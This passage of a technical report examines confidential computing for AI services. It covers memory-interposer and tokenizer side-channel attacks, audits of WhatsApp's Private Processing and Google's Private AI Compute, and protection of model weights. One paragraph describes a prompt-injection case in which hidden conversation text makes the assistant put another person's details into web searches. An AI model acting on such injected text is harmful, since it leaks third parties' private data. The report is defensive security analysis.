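**Physical controls.** eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* recommends restricting access to the servers. The provider can lock the racks, film them, and inspect the memory modules after every repair and delivery. DDRop takes minutes to install, so an occasional audit is a poor substitute for controlling who enters. Measuring the memory's speed will not reveal DDRop's board.

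Intel can revoke a server's certificate if it learns that someone has extracted the key. But attestation can't detect an interposer that only observes, and a thief has no reason to publish the key, so revocation will mostly affect keys extracted by researchers or careless criminals.

**Constant-time code** is the right defense against page-fault and cache attacks on small pieces of software. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's table with an oblivious one, in which every lookup looks the same from outside. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, which is little compared with the time the model needs for a short prompt. *OTRO* (2026) proposes a tokenizer based on square-root oblivious RAM, an older technique that keeps shuffling a table so that repeated lookups of one word touch different places. The hospital can reasonably ask its software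 supplier for a tokenizer of this kind, but not for a constant-time browser or search index, which handle the same patients' names.

Code can also make repeated values encrypt differently. According to an article quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, TEE.fail suggests storing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory the data uses, which is acceptable for a few signing keys but not for a whole virtual machine. It also doesn't protect against dropped writes.

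The original SGX ensured memory freshness with a tree of counters that detected old data. The counters also fed into the encryption, so the same data produced a new ciphertext after each write. This protection is hard to scale because the tree grows with the memory it covers. If every 64-byte record in the tree covers eight blocks or records below it, protecting 128 MB takes seven levels, while protecting a 512 GB server takes eleven levels and about 73 GB for the tree. Checking a read on that server could then require up to eleven more reads, although the processor would keep the most-used records in its cache and usually stop sooner.

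Server makers chose capacity instead. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that offers both, but Intel has indicated that microcode updates cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. The hospital should therefore assume that any server it can rent today will be vulnerable to interposer attacks for as long as it is in service.

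## Judging a provider's claim

Instead of renting a server and setting up its own protection, the hospital could buy a finished AI service from a company that says it cannot see its customers' data. Meta makes this kind of promise in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), which describes a system for processing messages "where no one — including Meta and WhatsApp — can access them". Confidential computing still lacked security certifications when ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) appeared, so the hospital cannot ask for a certificate and has to divide the company's promise into claims it can check.

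### Seven questions

| Question | What to ask for | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which data does the promise cover? | A list that includes logs, search queries and message sizes | Error logs contain parts of prompts |
| Which attackers does it cover? | A threat model that names administrators, the company itself, its suppliers and people with physical access | The promise holds against an administrator but not against the company |
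| What code handles the data? | Measurements, source code and a reproducible build | The measurement matches a program that no outsider has read |
| Who verifies that this code is running? | A check by the customer's software before it sends any data | The provider checks its own machines |
| Where is the data readable? | Every place, including GPUs and outside tools | The agent sends patient details to a search engine |
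| Who can update the software? | The approval rules and a public record of every version | One customer gets a special version |
| What happens after a hardware flaw? | A deadline for fixes and a rule for stopping the service | Servers run for months with a known flaw |

The hospital should also ask what each answer is based on. It can repeat some checks itself, such as verifying the signature on an attestation report. An auditor with access to private code can confirm more, but only for the version and parts the auditor examined, and the hospital has to trust the provider about everything else.

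### How a WhatsApp message reaches the model

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the participants' devices can read them. A server that summarises a user's unread messages has to read them too. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) discuss this conflict in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. They contrast letting a server read messages with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption, and question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem.

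Private Processing runs in SEV-SNP confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated on 20 October 2026, describes the path of a request:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, which shows that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user but not which one.
2. The phone sends its request through a relay run by the internet company Fastly. The relay removes the phone's network address and cannot read the request. Meta's gateway then picks a confidential VM without knowing who is asking.
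3. The VM returns an attestation report. The phone checks AMD's signatures, the firmware version and the VM's settings, and confirms that Cloudflare has logged the measurements.
4. The phone sends the messages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM. A program there, the orchestrator, passes them over further attested connections to the VMs that run the models.
5. The summary returns to the phone. Meta says that the servers keep no copy.

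The relay and the token make it harder to attack a chosen person. Suppose an insider has put an interposer in one of 1,000 servers. If Meta's gateway recognised a journalist, the insider could try to steer all the journalist's requests to that server. If the gateway spreads anonymous requests evenly, the server receives only about one in 1,000 of them. Some features now connect the phone directly to the VM after the gateway has chosen a server, which may reveal the phone's network address to Meta. The hospital's rented server has no comparable protection, because the provider knows which customer is using it.

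### Private Processing's answers

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Messages and the model's answers, but not web search queries | Auditors examined message summaries; Meta's word for other features |
| Which attackers? | Meta's insiders, suppliers and malicious users; not collusion with the chip makers | Meta's threat model |
| What code? | Programs whose hashes are in Cloudflare's log | Researchers can inspect released programs; auditors saw private source code |
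| Who verifies? | The WhatsApp app, which Meta writes | Auditors examined the app; users can export attestation reports |
| Where is data readable? | On the phone and inside the protected VMs and GPUs; search queries also at Meta and search companies | Auditors found no other exposure on the servers; Meta discloses the searches |
| Who can update? | Meta, after Cloudflare signs the new version's hash | The app checks the signature |
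| After a hardware flaw? | Meta patches its servers and may switch the service off | Meta's word |

The log covers models, system prompts, programs, lists of withdrawn versions and the identities of approved processors. Meta releases the last three to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and prompts private, so researchers can tell that a prompt has changed but can't read the new version.

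Meta notes that this is "a simple log maintained by a third party", without a Merkle tree. In a Merkle-tree log, each new state depends on all earlier entries, so anyone who saved an old state can detect a deletion. With this log, outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to delete entries.

Researchers may also see a program too late. Meta releases a new base image for its VMs about once a week, and each image expires within weeks. If an image contains a security fix that a supplier wants to keep secret for now, Meta may withhold the image from researchers, typically for up to 90 days. The image could handle messages and expire before any outside researcher reads it. Meta can withdraw a bad version faster, because it issues a new list of withdrawn versions every three hours. But each list stays valid for 24 hours, so an attacker who holds back the new one could keep using a withdrawn version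 for up to a day.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its review in February 2025, reading the source code and running Meta's VMs under modified hypervisors (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, mainly reading source code (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*).

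Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or that its servers kept the data afterwards. They did not test physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. Apart from the unmeasured settings and missing challenge that Meta had to fix, the two firms reported these problems:

| Problem | What it could have allowed | State after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
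| The VM did not check the GPU's attestation | The host could have supplied an altered GPU | Fixed |
| The app accepted any genuine AMD processor | An attacker could have used a key extracted from a chip elsewhere | Partly fixed |
| The app accepted old VM images indefinitely | An attacker could have run a version with known flaws | Fixed |
| Meta distributed the encryption keys for relayed requests | Meta could have given one user a special key and recognised that user's requests | Fixed; Fastly distributes the keys |
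| The hypervisor could add network interfaces to the VM | Private data could have left through them | Fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the VM images | Nobody outside could match the source code to the running program | Partly fixed |
| The tokenizer might leak text through the processor's caches | The host could have inferred parts of a message | Not fixed |

NCC Group counted 21 problems in all. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk problem for later work.

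Meta partly fixed the processor problem by recording the identity of each processor when it first joined the system and publishing that record. An outsider can now see if Meta adds a processor whose key is publicly known to be stolen. But the record does not prove that nobody tampered with a processor before it joined.

Hess and colleagues rated the tokenizer problem "informational", their lowest category, and Meta replied that it would follow the research. The problem looks more serious after Hornetz and colleagues' attack on a tokenizer under TDX, although they did not test WhatsApp. A customer of any similar service should ask whether the provider has replaced its tokenizer.

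Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log included the processors' identities. TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues published two months later, weakened that conclusion because the log doesn't protect against an interposer in one of Meta's own servers.

Bakos Lang and colleagues write that even with every fix in place, users must trust Meta to keep malicious behaviour out of its private software, to control its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent is the damage to their reputations if someone discovered the collusion.

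### Changes since the audits

The two reviews covered the early 2025 code for message summaries. Meta has since added Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant that runs on the same system, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. A favorable audit of summaries is only indirect evidence about a chatbot that can search the web.

When the assistant needs current information, the model writes a search query from the user's question and the conversation. The VM sends the query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta removes the user's identity, shows the user each query, and lets users turn searching off. It allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each question, so up to 500 characters can leave the protected system, which is enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis.

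Meta says it designed the model and its prompts to put as little as possible in a query, but outsiders cannot check the prompts because Meta keeps them private. Meta also claims that prompt injection "does not expose any data to outside parties", on the grounds that features on the system do not share data with anyone. This claim is too strong when web search is on, because hidden text in a conversation could make the model search for another person's details. Meta itself gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

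The attested connection also has a known weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July that relay attacks affect Private Processing. Meta's October white paper still describes a design based on a challenge and the server's public key.

Meta's plan for hardware flaws is vague. If a flaw weakens the system and no fix is close, the company "will evaluate disabling" Private Processing. The 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP make this a practical question, though whether Meta's servers are vulnerable depends on their processors and firmware. The app rejects servers whose firmware is older than a minimum version, but that minimum is built into the app, so Meta can raise it only by updating the app on users' phones.

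For a user worried about a single dishonest Meta employee, the evidence is good, because two firms examined the code and the app refuses software that Cloudflare has not signed. The evidence is much weaker for a user worried about Meta as a company, because Meta writes the app, owns the buildings and chooses the private prompts.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google offers a similar service for AI features on phones, *Private AI Compute*, but it makes some of the hardware itself. Google promises to keep users' data "isolated and private to you" while Gemini models process it on Google's servers. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the system uses an AMD-based TEE to encrypt memory and isolate it from the host. The models run on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In its technical brief, Google describes a hardened TPU platform with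 privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE".

The word "comparable" matters because of who makes the chip. Meta would need AMD's help, a stolen key or a hardware attack to fake a WhatsApp server's attestation. Google designs the TPU, operates the servers and supplies the model, so any proof that a TPU is genuine and correctly configured ultimately comes from Google.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), published on 11 November, covers a series of reviews that Google commissioned. NCC Group reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public summary. They examined the architecture, the encrypted channels, the hardened TPU platform and the source code of the server that receives requests. The AMD platform and the phone apps were outside the scope.

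| | WhatsApp's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | AMD | AMD |
| AI chip | NVIDIA, independent of the operator | Google, the operator |
| Reviewed by | Trail of Bits and NCC Group | NCC Group |
| Outside the reviews | AMD and NVIDIA firmware | AMD platform and phone apps |
| Rests on the operator's word | Security of the buildings; content of private prompts | Security of the buildings; authenticity of the TPUs |

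The review left out the phone apps, which is a significant gap because one of the severe flaws in WhatsApp's system, the unchecked firmware version, was in the app. The review would not have found a similar flaw in Google's apps. It is also more than a year old, so a customer should ask Google which parts have changed and whether anyone has examined the new versions.

The TPU platform may be just as secure as an NVIDIA GPU, whose confidential mode is not fully documented either, but Google's customers have fewer independent parties to rely on. Private AI Compute may well protect users from Google's employees, but Google's assurance about its own chip is of little use to someone who does not trust the company.

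### Placing model weights on a rented server

The developer that licenses the 30-billion-parameter model to the hospital has different needs:

| | The hospital | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Thousands of records that change daily | One 30 GB file that rarely changes |
| Possible attackers | The provider and outside intruders | The provider, outside intruders and the hospital |
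| Effect of one successful theft | Exposes the records on that server | Exposes the entire model permanently |
| Need for current data and a working service | High | Low |
| Software to inspect | Everything that reads prompts or records | Everything that can read the weights |

Anyone who controls the guest can copy the weights, be it a hospital administrator or an attacker who broke in through the agent's browser. The developer should therefore insist on a separate confidential VM for the model and its GPU, with no shell, browser or login. The agent would run in its own VM and send prompts over an attested connection.

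This arrangement protects the developer, but the hospital's prompts now go to a VM the hospital does not control. If the developer wrote the software in that VM, the software could secretly send patient records to the developer. Both parties therefore have to be able to inspect the software and approve the same measurement.

They can do this if the program is public and only the weights are secret. Meta does this for WhatsApp, with the open-source serving program vLLM, a private model and a logged hash of the weights. It also uses a file format that can hold only weights. Hess and colleagues had found models stored as Python "pickle" files, which can run code when a program loads them. A private pickle file could run code that neither party had approved, so the hospital should refuse that format.

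The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the model's VM. Wang and colleagues measured 43.85 tokens a second, so one answer needs roughly 175 bytes a second at about four bytes per token. A limit of 10,000 bytes a second would leave room for more than 50 answers at once, but copying 30 GB would take about 35 days, giving the developer time to notice a theft. The limit offers little protection for the hospital's data, because a short patient record could leave in under a second. It also does not stop a host that has broken the hardware protection and can read the weights directly.

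The developer can lose the weights to a single forged attestation report, so its key service should be stricter than the hospital's. It should release the key only to listed processors with current firmware, and stop releasing it when researchers disclose a serious flaw, even if the hospital's agent then cannot restart. The hospital may need the agent that day, so the two parties have to settle this conflict in the contract beforehand.

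The developer should also check what a vendor means by "attestation". *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide from the US research organisation RAND, uses the word for assurances about a model's performance or fairness as well as about hardware. A compliance document may be useful, but it does not prove which program will receive the decryption key. RAND also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset storage company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and DDRop show that this is false for current server processors.

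Tests by Gu and colleagues and by Asad and Grunseid provide evidence for some of the GPU protection the developer needs. The developer can pay an auditor to examine the software in the model's VM, but has only the provider's word that nobody has attached an interposer to the server.

This risk is probably acceptable for a model that the developer already licenses to many hospitals, especially if similar models are freely available. If the weights are valuable enough that a state would try to steal them, the developer should keep them on servers in buildings the developer controls.
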